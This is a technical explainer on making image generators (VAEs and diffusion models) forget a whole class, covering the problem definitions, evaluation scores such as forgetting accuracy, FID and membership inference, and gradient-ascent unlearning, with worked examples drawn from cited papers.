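# Making a Generative Model Forget a Whole Class

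## What does it mean for a generative model to forget a class?

Class forgetting means altering a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen kind of image but still produces all the others as before. The chosen kind is called the *forget class*, such as a handwritten digit, an animal, a real person's face, or nudity. The others are the *retained classes*. Class forgetting is part of machine unlearning, the study of how to undo part of a model's training without starting over. It is called *concept erasure* when the target is specified by words rather than a label.

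*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) gives a small example using a model trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model draws whichever digit from 0 to 9 it is given. When Heng and Soh requested zeros, a separate classifier gave the drawings an average probability of 96.7% of showing a 0. They then trained the model further without any of the original training images. When they requested zeros again, the probability fell to 5.8%, below the 10% expected from a blind guess among ten digits. The model now produced random static for zeros but drew the other nine digits as before.

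So the model no longer draws zeros on request, but it may still be able to draw them. Much of the research is about whether it can.

### Why people want it

Heng and Soh had deepfakes in mind, which are convincing fake pictures of real people, including nude pictures of celebrities. Copyright is another motive. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by machine-learning researchers and legal scholars, discusses models that draw Spiderman or Mickey Mouse. Another motive is what the training data contains. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) points to the discovery of child sexual abuse material in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web. There is now legal pressure too, as an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply in December 2026.

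The obvious remedy is to delete the class from the training data and train again. Heng and Soh give two reasons why developers avoid this. Sorting through billions of images is hard in itself, and every new concept on the list would call for another full training run. Bogen and colleagues add that retraining from scratch throws away whatever the earlier training achieved. (How well the expensive route works for those who do pay for it is a matter for a later section.)

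A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks unwanted pictures, which takes much less work. But anyone who has the model's weights can run it without the filter, and, as Bogen and colleagues observe, a filter that recognises Spiderman must itself be trained on Spiderman. These drawbacks are why researchers are interested in changing the weights of an existing model.

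### How a VAE draws a digit

The MNIST model above is a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a design that Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). To generate an image, it draws a list of random numbers $z$, the *latent vector*, from a standard bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$. A neural network, the *decoder*, then turns $z$ into an image $x$. To let a user choose the digit, Heng and Soh also feed the network a label $c$, a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the position of the wanted digit and 0 everywhere else. The same latent vector can yield any of the ten digits, depending on the label.

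Ideally, training would adjust the decoder's weights $\theta$ to maximise the likelihood of the training images, that is, the probability the model assigns to them:

$$p_\theta(x\mid c)=\int p_\theta(x\mid z,c)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

The integral runs over every possible latent vector, and for a neural decoder nobody can compute it. Kingma and Welling's way round is a second network, the *encoder* $q_\phi(z\mid x,c)$, which takes an image and proposes latent vectors that could have produced it. With the label added, their central identity reads

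$$\log p_\theta(x\mid c)=\mathrm{ELBO}(x\mid c)+D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x,c)\big),$$

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x\mid c)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x,c)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z,c)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x,c)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Both terms of the ELBO are computable. The first is higher when the decoder reconstructs the image more accurately from latent vectors sampled from the encoder's distribution. The second keeps that distribution close to the one from which latent vectors are drawn at generation time.

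The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood because the divergence in the first equation cannot be negative. Training that raises the ELBO far enough must therefore raise the likelihood too, but training that lowers the ELBO need not lower the likelihood. Suppose an image of a 0 has a log-likelihood of −80 and an ELBO of −85. Further training could lower the ELBO to −200 and leave the log-likelihood at −80, because the gap between them can widen from 5 to 120. Training a VAE to lower the ELBO of zeros therefore does not guarantee that it forgets them.

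### How a diffusion model draws one

Most of the image generators that people worry about are diffusion models, which arrive at a picture through many small corrections to random noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most forgetting methods build. Training starts by spoiling real images. Given a clean image $x_0$ and a step number $t$ between 1 and $T$, the noisy version is

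$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s\le t}\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_s=1-\beta_s$. The small constants $\beta_s$ fix how much noise each step adds. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, so that almost nothing of the picture survives at the end.

A neural network, the *denoiser* $\epsilon_\theta$, then learns to predict which noise went in. Each round of training picks an image, a step and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula above, and nudges the weights to shrink the squared error:

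$$L_{\text{simple}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2 .$$

(The 2020 denoiser had no label; the conditional kind simply takes $c$ as one more input.) To generate, the computer starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards, at each step taking out a portion of the predicted noise and adding a little fresh noise $\eta$, except at the last step:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\Big)+\sigma_t\eta .$$

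Diffusion training rests on the same kind of bound as the VAE. Ho and colleagues show that the negative ELBO of a diffusion model is, apart from some end terms, a weighted sum of these squared errors, one for each step, with weights $\beta_t^2/\big(2\sigma_t^2\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$. $L_{\text{simple}}$ sets all the weights to 1, which loses some accuracy as a bound but produces better images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it lowered FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17. The sign matters for later derivations, because a low denoising error corresponds to a high ELBO. Heng and Soh print the squared error itself under the name ELBO, so their objective, which maximises the ELBO, makes sense only with a minus sign in front of that error.

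### Labels, prompts and guidance

The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion takes a text prompt instead of a label. A separate text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which enter the denoiser at every step through *cross-attention* layers that relate regions of the image to words of the prompt (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023). The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The denoiser works on a compressed code of the image, and a decoder converts the final code into pixels.

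Feeding in a label or prompt often steers the result too weakly, and nearly all such models add *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans proposed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training they replace the label, at random and with a fixed probability, by a blank $\varnothing$. One network thereby learns two jobs: to denoise images of a given class, and to denoise images in general. At generation time they combine the two predictions,

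$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing).$$

With $w=0$ this is the ordinary labelled prediction. Many papers write the same formula as $\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)]$, where $s=1+w$ and the bracketed term is the direction in which the label changes the prediction. At $s=0$ the label has no effect, and above $s=1$ the sampler goes further in that direction than it would with the labelled prediction alone. *Generative Models* (2026), a recent textbook, explains that the images then fit the label better and vary less.

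Ho and Salimans motivate the formula with Bayes' rule. If both predictions were exact, the bracket would be proportional to the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x_t)$, the log-probability that a classifier would give the label, so guidance would push the sample toward images that a classifier would assign to class $c$ with high probability. They add that this does not hold exactly for real networks.

An obvious way to make the model forget a class is to change the bracketed term. Reversing its sign moves the sampler away from the class, and setting it to zero removes the label's effect. Neither change has to alter the blank-label prediction, which the model learned from every class. Without a label, an MNIST model draws a zero about one time in ten. If a method changes only the response to the label 0, its objective doesn't require the model to stop drawing zeros when no label is given, although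 some spillover is likely because the two predictions share weights.

### The problem stated

Split the training data $D$ into a part to forget and a part to retain, $D=D_f\cup D_r$. Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, write the matching split of the data distribution as a mixture,

$$p^*=\pi\,p_F+(1-\pi)\,p_R ,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the data to be forgotten. For a model without labels the target is then simply $p_R$. Zeros make up about a tenth of MNIST, so after perfect forgetting each remaining digit should turn up about one time in nine instead of one in ten. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) states the same aim in terms of regions of image space. If $S_f$ contains the images that show the forget class and $S_r$ those that show the retained classes, a sample $x$ from the altered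 model should satisfy

$$\Pr(x\in S_f)\to 0,\qquad \Pr(x\in S_r)\to 1 .$$

When a model generates images from labels, forgetting a class involves two requirements. For every retained label, the altered model should produce the same distribution of images as the original. For the forget label, it should produce almost no images in $S_f$. The second requirement doesn't specify what the model should produce instead, so either static or a well-drawn 7 would satisfy it.

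Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, a survey, put both demands into one optimisation problem. In simplified form, with $P$ for the original model and $Q$ for the altered one, it is

$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\Pi_R}\big[d\big(Q(\cdot\mid c),P(\cdot\mid c)\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\Pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q(\cdot\mid c)}\big[h(c,x)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

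The left side measures how far the model's outputs for retained requests, drawn from $\Pi_R$, have drifted from the original model's. On the right, $h$ scores from 0 to 1 how clearly an output shows the forget class, and the supremum takes the worst case over ways of asking for it, whether by name, paraphrase or hint. Either half alone is trivial to satisfy, since a model that returns static for every request meets the constraint and the unmodified original has zero drift. The full version adds a penalty for the resources the procedure uses and extra weight on near neighbours of the forget class, since a model made to forget Labradors is most likely to forget golden retrievers too.

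The definition depends on $h$. For digits, a classifier can serve as $h$, and few people would object. For Spiderman, Bogen and colleagues ask whether a photograph of someone in a Halloween costume counts, and they point out that copyright law's own test, "substantial similarity", does not reduce to a formula. Someone has to settle such cases before the optimisation problem is well defined.

Researchers also differ over which data a method may use, and this affects comparisons between methods. Heng and Soh use none of the original dataset, only images that the model generates. Leonov and colleagues use real examples of the forget class but none of the retained classes. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, assume access to real examples of both.

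### Suppression, remapping and removal

People use the word "forget" for at least three different results.

*Suppression* means that the model no longer produces the class, whatever its weights still hold. Mandal and Gottwald formalise it as $\Pr(\mathrm{sim}(x,D_f)\ge\delta)\le\varepsilon$, meaning that a generated image $x$ rarely reaches a similarity of $\delta$ to the forget data $D_f$. They say that this does not show the data have left the weights, and that an attacker might still recover the data.

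*Remapping* attaches the forgotten label to something else. Heng and Soh trained Stable Diffusion to answer prompts containing "Brad Pitt" with pictures of an ordinary middle-aged man and, in a second experiment, with clowns. The *surrogate distribution* is the set of images a model learns to produce in place of the forget class; in the MNIST case, these were images of static. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) write in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that most earlier erasure methods map the unwanted concept to a fixed generic one or to an empty prompt. Remapping is best thought of as one way to achieve suppression. It changes what the model produces for a name, but does not by itself prevent prompts without the name from producing the same images.

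*Removal* is a stricter standard. The model should behave like a *retrained reference model*, one trained from scratch on the retained classes only, even when researchers probe it or train it again. This comparison is feasible for small models, and Heng and Soh trained a nine-class CIFAR-10 model as a baseline for image quality. Feng and colleagues object to using retraining to define success in generative models. They argue that it usually takes too much computation, and that similar weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the class out of the outputs. The second point seems right about weights, but it is a weaker objection to comparing behaviour, which is what removal in this sense requires.

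*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) makes a related distinction between two mechanisms. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the label or prompt no longer steers the model toward the class, but the model may still be able to draw it. In *destruction-based removal*, the prompt still steers toward images of the class, but those images have become improbable, so the model produces a similar image instead. A single output can't show which has happened, because a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even for a string of gibberish. If "image of a dog" produces a coherent picture without a dog, either mechanism could be responsible. The tests that try to tell the two apart come later.

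Bogen and colleagues argue that neither suppression nor removal guarantees the other. People are more surprised that removal can fail to suppress a concept than that suppression can fail to remove it. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model that can generate images in Mickey Mouse's likeness even though the only in-copyright pictures of him in its training set were those that appeared in people's personal photographs. A model generalises, so deleting some sources of a concept need not delete the concept. The photographs could be deleted too, but somebody would then have to decide where the class ends. Deleting everything related to Spiderman might mean deleting comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. This difficulty hardly arises with MNIST, because every image carries a label. That makes removal easier to study on digits, but the results are a poor guide to how hard it is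 elsewhere.

Most practical work aims at suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, gives two reasons. True removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and can damage the model's other abilities. Irreversible erasure is also hard to guarantee.

### Classes and particular images

Forgetting a class also differs from *data unlearning*, which means removing the influence of particular training images. Data unlearning is the older problem, and it is motivated mainly by the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If a woman asks a company to delete one photograph of her face from its training set, the company must remove that photograph's influence on the model, but the model can still be able to draw faces.

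Alberti and colleagues tested a small version of this task by training a model on MNIST plus one T-shirt picture from a clothing dataset, then trying to remove the T-shirt. They argue that data unlearning, unlike concept erasure, has a concrete standard, which is retraining without the deleted images. Under this standard, a model may still generate a deleted image if it could have learned to do so from the remaining data, but that would count as failure when the goal is to forget a class.

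Class unlearning and data unlearning also give the engineer different things to work with. In class unlearning, Leonov and colleagues note, the engineer usually gets a label but no sample images, and can use the label to generate images of the class. In data unlearning, the engineer gets the samples but may have no label to remap. Alberti and colleagues remark that on MNIST, Selective Amnesia turns the 0 label into static, whereas in data unlearning a request for 0 should produce digits from 1 to 9. The static falls short of their standard because training on only the other nine digits would not teach a model to respond to 0 that way.

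When every image has a label, forgetting a class can also be a case of forgetting specific data, since an engineer can choose all the images of that class as the data to delete. Mandal and Gottwald do this with MNIST digits and with male faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They kept to whole classes partly because it is hard to tell from a model's output whether it has forgotten a single image. With a class, they could count how many generated samples still belonged to it.

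## How is forgetting measured?

Researchers test whether an altered generator still produces the forget class and whether its images of the retained classes have got worse. For the first test, nearly everyone uses a classifier, a separate network trained on real labelled images that takes a generated image $x$ and returns a probability $P_\phi(y\mid x)$ for each class $y$. For the second, researchers mostly compare statistics of the generated images with those of real ones. Both methods have gaps, and the scores often disagree.

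### Scores from a classifier

The simplest score is forgetting accuracy (FA), the share of images requested as the forget class $c_f$ that the classifier still assigns to it:

$$\mathrm{FA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_y P_\phi(y\mid x_i)=c_f\Big],$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are images that the model generates for the label $c_f$. Lower is better. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Forget Vectors at Play*, compute it on 500 images per class. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, report the complement, unlearning accuracy (UA), which is 1 − FA.

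FA counts only the classifier's top choice, so an image classified as 45% "cat" and 55% "dog" adds nothing to the FA of cats. FA also covers only images generated from the class label at one guidance strength. A model with an FA of zero may still draw the class when it receives no label, or when a prompt hints at the class.

Heng and Soh use a softer score, the mean probability of the forget class:

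$$\bar P_f=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c_f)}\big[P_\phi(c_f\mid x)\big].$$

This average fell from 96.7% to 5.8% for MNIST zeros. It counts the partly cat-like images that FA leaves out, but it can hide rare failures. After Heng and Soh trained Stable Diffusion to forget Brad Pitt, a celebrity detector gave the faces it found an average 7.5% probability of being him, with a standard deviation of 19.3%. They explain that most faces scored very low and a few scored very high. The high-scoring faces are the ones that matter for preventing deepfakes.

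Their third score is classifier entropy, which measures how undecided the classifier is:

$$H=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c_f)}\Big[-\sum_y P_\phi(y\mid x)\ln P_\phi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The average entropy of the classifier's predictions is 0 when it assigns all its probability to one class for every image. With ten classes, the maximum is $\ln 10=2.30$, which it reaches when every class gets 10% for every image. Heng and Soh wanted their MNIST model to produce static when prompted for the digit zero. A classifier should spread its probability across the classes when given static, so they looked for high entropy.

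Suppose someone has altered a ten-digit model to forget 0. The three scores then depend heavily on what the model draws for that label:

| Output for the label 0 | FA | Mean probability of 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 every time | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Clear digits from 1 to 9, equally often | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A clear 0 half the time, otherwise a clear 7 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Static, with 10% for every digit | undefined (ten-way tie) | 10% | 2.30 |
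| Static, with 12% for 0 and 9.8% for each other digit | 100% | 12% | 2.30 |

A model that always draws a 7 has a perfect FA but the lowest possible entropy. In the bottom row, the entropy is almost ideal but FA is the worst possible, because a 12% probability is enough to make 0 the top choice every time.

Entropy also can't separate the first two rows, because the formula treats each image separately. Averaging the classifier's predictions over all the images before taking the entropy would give 0 for the constant 7 and $\ln 9=2.20$ for the even mixture. Sun and colleagues report a simpler measure, the share of images that fall into the most common substitute class. On CIFAR-10, SalUn and their own method both reduced FA to 1.4% or less, but the most common substitute class accounted for 97.0–99.2% of the images under SalUn and only 18.0–27.8% under their method.

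The choice of score can also change which of two settings looks better. Heng and Soh made a CIFAR-10 model forget airplanes, using a penalty that keeps the weights near their old values. Making the penalty five times stronger lowered the mean probability of "airplane" from 15.6% to 14.2%, which suggests better forgetting, but it also lowered the entropy from 1.47 to 1.17, which suggests worse forgetting. Heng and Soh interpret the lower entropy as a sign that some information leaks into the images.

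That interpretation depends on how a classifier scores static, which is unlike anything in its training set. A classifier for ten kinds of photograph has no option for "none of these", and its training doesn't establish how it should divide its probability when the picture is noise. It might give frogs a higher probability, for example, so an entropy of 1.47 could come from the classifier rather than from any trace of an airplane. Scores that look too good need the same caution. A mean probability of 5.8% doesn't mean deeper forgetting than the 10% of a blind guess. A simple control would be to score static from a random-number generator with the same classifier.

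### Classifier errors and thresholds

Classifiers also mislabel some ordinary images, so researchers have to decide how many errors to allow for. Mandal and Gottwald count a class as forgotten once the classifier assigns fewer than a set percentage of the generated images to it. Their classifiers are about 98% accurate on MNIST and CelebA, so they set the threshold there at 2%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy is about 82% and the threshold is 18%.

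The ImageNet threshold seems too generous. An overall error rate of 18% doesn't mean that the classifier takes 18% of other dogs for golden retrievers. Say it recognises a share $s$ of real forget-class images and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. If the true rate of forget-class images is $p$, the measured rate $m$ is

$$m=sp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s=0.82$ and, for illustration, $f=0.05$, a measured rate of 18% corresponds to a true rate of about 17%. So about one image in six could still show a golden retriever when the breed counts as forgotten in the experiment.

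For nudity and for real people, researchers replace the classifier with a detector, whose settings matter just as much. NudeNet, the usual detector of exposed body parts, gives each detection a confidence score. Heng and Soh count only detections above 0.6, while Sun and colleagues set the threshold to 0 and count them all, so their totals aren't comparable. The celebrity detector's score covers only images in which it finds a face, so a method that ruins faces can do well on it. Heng and Soh suspect this happened with one competing method, which had the lowest score for Brad Pitt and tended to produce distorted, low-quality faces.

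### What zero out of 500 means

Some of the FA values that Sun and colleagues report are exactly zero, on 500 images. Even with a flawless classifier, this doesn't put the true rate at zero. If the model produces the forget class with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

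$$(1-p)^{500}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.006 .$$

So the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 images per million. When $n$ samples contain no failures, the upper bound is about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$. Lowering the bound to one image per million would take about three million samples without a failure.

Small differences in FA mean little for the same reason. On 500 images, an FA of 0.2% is one image, and it raises the upper bound to about 0.9%, from 0.6% for an FA of 0. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble users' requests, but someone trying to get the class back will not ask in the ordinary way.

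### Scores for the retained classes

The standard score for image quality is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. It uses Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, to convert every image into 2,048 numbers, or features. With $\mu_r,\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of the real images' features, and $\mu_g,\Sigma_g$ for those of the generated images,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big).$$

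Researchers who study forgetting usually compute Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on the retained classes only, where a lower score is better. FID combines sharpness and variety in one number and pools all the retained classes. If an ImageNet model forgets Labradors and loses golden retrievers as well, the other 998 retained classes will keep its FID low. FID also uses features from a network trained on photographs, which may be unreliable for handwritten digits.

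Precision and recall separate quality from variety. In the common version, one draws a ball around the features of each real image, reaching as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the real images. Together the balls form a region $M_r$. The generated images give a region $M_g$ in the same way. With $\varphi(x)$ for the features of an image,

$$\text{precision}=\Pr_{x\ \text{generated}}\big[\varphi(x)\in M_g^{\,\prime}\big],\quad M_g^{\,\prime}=M_r,\qquad \text{recall}=\Pr_{x\ \text{real}}\big[\varphi(x)\in M_g\big].$$

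Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region of the generated ones. A model that generates the same realistic frog every time has high precision and low recall. Both scores depend on $k$ and on the number of images, and a single outlier can inflate the region of its set because its ball is very large.

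The airplane experiment shows why it helps to measure precision and recall as well as FID. After forgetting, FID on the nine retained classes fell from 9.67 to 9.08, which on its own would suggest that the model had improved. Precision rose from 0.390 to 0.412, but recall dropped from 0.788 to 0.767. Heng and Soh conclude that the model had overfitted slightly, so its images were cleaner but less varied.

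Sun and colleagues also report retain accuracy (RA), the share of images requested as retained classes that a classifier assigns to the right class. RA doesn't measure variety, and it too can conflict with FID. They tested DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model with 675 million weights that generates ImageNet photographs by label. Under their method, RA fell from 98.1% to between 95.8% and 97.4%, depending on the class forgotten, while FID improved from 24.63 to between 16.91 and 19.09. This may be because they sampled with strong guidance, which raises FID by making images less varied. Anything that slightly weakens the guidance could then lower FID without improving any individual image.

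For models that take prompts, the usual counterpart of RA is the CLIP score. A network called CLIP converts the image and the prompt into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. It measures how well the image matches the prompt, but is a poor measure of image quality.

### Why FID values don't carry over between papers

DiT-XL/2's developers reported an FID of about 2.3 using 50,000 samples. Mandal and Gottwald measured about 12 for the same model with 22,000 samples, before any forgetting, and Sun and colleagues measured 24.63 with 10,000.

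Part of the difference is a bias that shrinks as the samples grow. Even if the generated features had exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the FID would be above zero on finite samples. The two sample means would differ by chance, and their squared difference can only add to the score. With $N$ generated and $M$ real images, this term averages $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\,(1/N+1/M)$. Errors in the estimated covariances add more, since each matrix has about two million separate entries to estimate.

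Mandal and Gottwald attribute their higher figure to sample size. Other settings probably contribute, because guidance also changes FID and ten points is a lot for sample size alone to explain. The choice of real images also affects FID. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compare 45,000 generated images with only 500 real ones per class, and their unaltered model scores around 19, while Heng and Soh's scores 9.67.

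In their Stable Diffusion tests, Sun and colleagues compare the altered model's pictures with those the original model generates from the same prompts and starting noise, instead of with real images. FID then measures drift from the original model, which is closer to what forgetting is supposed to avoid, but the result has little in common with an ordinary FID. FID scores can be safely compared only between models that one team has tested with one set of samples, settings and reference images.

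### PUL and u-FID

Models without labels need a different count, because nobody can request the forget class. Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, generate 5,000 random images before and after forgetting and let a classifier pick out the unwanted ones. If it finds $n_0$ before and $n_1$ after, the percentage of unlearning is

$$\mathrm{PUL}=\frac{n_0-n_1}{n_0}\times100\%.$$

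A higher PUL is better. Because PUL is relative to how often the original model produced the unwanted class, the same score can correspond to very different amounts of unwanted output. If the original model draws the digit 1 in a tenth of its images, a PUL of 75% means that about 125 of 5,000 images still show a 1. If the original model drew a 1 in half of its images, the same score would leave about 625.

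Their companion score, u-FID, is the FID between the real retained images and the altered model's images that remain after the classifier discards those of the forget class. This measures the quality of the retained classes separately from forgetting, so a model that has forgotten nothing can still have an excellent u-FID.

Results from Panda and colleagues show why PUL and u-FID need to be read together. When they trained an MNIST model to forget the digit 1, PUL rose from 75.06% after one pass through the data to 100% after five, while u-FID rose from 14.43 to 218.83. The final model is perfect by PUL alone, but its images of the other digits are badly degraded. When they removed the forgetting part of their objective and kept only the part that protects the old weights, u-FID was a good 7.48, but PUL was only 16.84%.

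### The retrained reference model

All these scores leave open what value a successful method ought to reach. A retrained reference model answers that directly. Zheng, Tai and Yeh (2026), in *Designing to Forget*, write its weights as

$$\theta'=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L(D_r,\theta),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary training loss and $D_r$ the data to retain. An unlearning method should produce weights $\tilde\theta$ whose outputs match, $F_{\tilde\theta}(x)\approx F_{\theta'}(x)$ for every input $x$. For generators, researchers usually settle for matching summary scores. Tai and colleagues report the gaps

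$$\Delta\mathrm{UA}=|\mathrm{UA}(\tilde\theta)-\mathrm{UA}(\theta')|,\qquad \Delta\mathrm{FID}=|\mathrm{FID}(\tilde\theta)-\mathrm{FID}(\theta')|.$$

The right target for UA is the score of a model retrained without the class, which can be below 100%. As a reference, Tai and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 diffusion models without one class at a time and then shrank them, because their method also shrinks the network. Averaged over five classes, the reference had a UA of 98.39%, so the classifier still assigned 1.6% of its images to a class that the model had never seen. One competing method had a higher UA, 98.89%, but its FID was 342.96, compared with 16.73 for the reference.

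The same experiment shows that UA can differ little between methods. A baseline that was only shrunk and trained further, with no unlearning step, reached 97.94%. Presumably the further training used only retained images and was enough to make the model lose the class. The spread between classes was about 1.7 points, larger than the gap between this baseline and the reference.

In models that take labels, the reference's training does not determine what it should draw for a label it never saw, so its response to that label depends partly on its random initialization. The reference is a more reliable guide to the retained classes and to what the model should draw without a label.

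The main obstacle to retraining a reference model is the compute it requires. Tai and colleagues used a small network and images of 32 by 32 pixels, yet retraining and shrinking their CIFAR-10 model took 398,622 seconds (about four and a half days) on one GPU, compared with a little over seven hours for their own method. Mandal and Gottwald trained no reference for DiT-XL/2 because it would have taken too much compute. Sun and colleagues call retraining large generators infeasible and instead compare their results with the original model and rival methods.

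As a substitute, Panda and colleagues train the original model for one more pass on the retained data. On MNIST, the resulting model still generated about a tenth as many 1s as before. It also started from weights that had learned the digit, so it is unsuitable for judging whether another model's weights still hold it.

### Membership inference

Every score so far depends on the images the model generates. Membership inference instead tests for signs that a given image was in the training set. The basic version works because training lowers the loss on the training images, often by more than on similar new ones. The tester computes the loss $\ell(x)$, which for a diffusion model is the denoising error, and guesses that $x$ was in the training set if $\ell(x)$ is below some threshold $\tau$. If an image no longer influences the model, the test should be no more likely to flag it as a training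 image than a similar new one.

Mandal and Gottwald summarise such attacks with three numbers. The first, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random training image has a lower loss than a random outside image:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr\big[\ell(x_{\text{in}})<\ell(x_{\text{out}})\big].$$

A value of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. The attack advantage is $\max_\tau(\mathrm{TPR}_\tau-\mathrm{FPR}_\tau)$, where TPR is the share of training images that the attack correctly identifies and FPR is the share of outside images that it wrongly identifies as training images. An advantage of 6% means the best threshold is right 53% of the time on a balanced set. They also report TPR when FPR is at most 1%, which shows whether an attacker can be confident about at least a few images. They could not report this for ImageNet because, with only 50 outside images per class, the smallest possible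 FPR above zero was 2%.

The choice of outside images can spoil the test. Comparing training images of a class with unseen images of the same class is fair. Mandal and Gottwald also tried treating the retained class as "in" and the forget class as "out", but rejected this for VAEs. Their VAEs had very different losses on the two classes even before forgetting, so a low loss could indicate an image's class without indicating whether the model had trained on it.

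For image classifiers, Sun and colleagues use a score named MIA-Efficacy. They train an attack to tell retained training images from test images, apply it to the forget data $D_f$, and compute

$$\text{MIA-Efficacy}=\frac{N_{tn}}{|D_f|},$$

where $N_{tn}$ is the number of forget images that the attack judges to be outside the training set. Higher looks better, but the right value again depends on the reference. When they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a classifier retrained without those images scored only 11.57%. The model had learned enough from similar pictures that most of the missing ones looked familiar.

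That result also shows why membership inference is an indirect test of class forgetting. It checks for traces of particular training images, but a model can generate excellent images of dogs without retaining a detectable trace of any one photograph. If the attack fails on the original model, its failure after unlearning is no evidence that the model has forgotten anything. Tai and colleagues omit the test, citing recent studies that found it unreliable for assessing data removal.

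## Can a class be forgotten by running the training in reverse?

*Gradient ascent* reverses training by raising the model's loss on images of the class to be forgotten, where ordinary training would lower it. Used alone, it tends to wreck the model, sometimes within a few dozen steps. Later methods limit the ascent or leave it out, and the ones that work best on VAEs mostly use ordinary training on the retained classes.

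### Gradient ascent

Let $\mathcal L(\theta,x)$ be the training loss on one image, which is the negative ELBO for a VAE and the squared denoising error for a diffusion model. Averaging its gradient over the forget data and over the retained data gives two vectors:

$$g_f=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta,x),\qquad g_r=\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta,x).$$

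Gradient ascent reverses an ordinary training step by moving the weights along the gradient of the forget loss, $g_f$, instead of against it. The update is $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,g_f$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the forget loss by about $g_f\cdot\delta$ and the retain loss, whose gradient is $g_r$, by about $g_r\cdot\delta$. The damage to the retained classes therefore depends on the angle between the two gradients.

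Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_f=(0.8,0.6)$. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product, 0.8, is also the cosine of the angle between them. Ascent along $g_f$ raises the forget loss at a rate of 1 per unit step and the retain loss at a rate of 0.8, so it harms the retained classes almost as much as the forget class. This overlap is realistic, since Mandal and Gottwald measured a cosine of about 0.8 in a large diffusion model before making it forget golden retrievers.

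The gradients don't always overlap like this. If training had reached an exact minimum of the loss on all the data, the combined gradient would be zero, so $g_r$ and $g_f$ would point in opposite directions and the first ascent step would lower the retain loss. Mandal and Gottwald analyse a linear regression model that starts in this position. Real networks don't reach an exact minimum, though. Even if they did, the gradients in a model with 1,000 classes would only have to cancel in total, so those for two similar breeds of dog could still point the same way.

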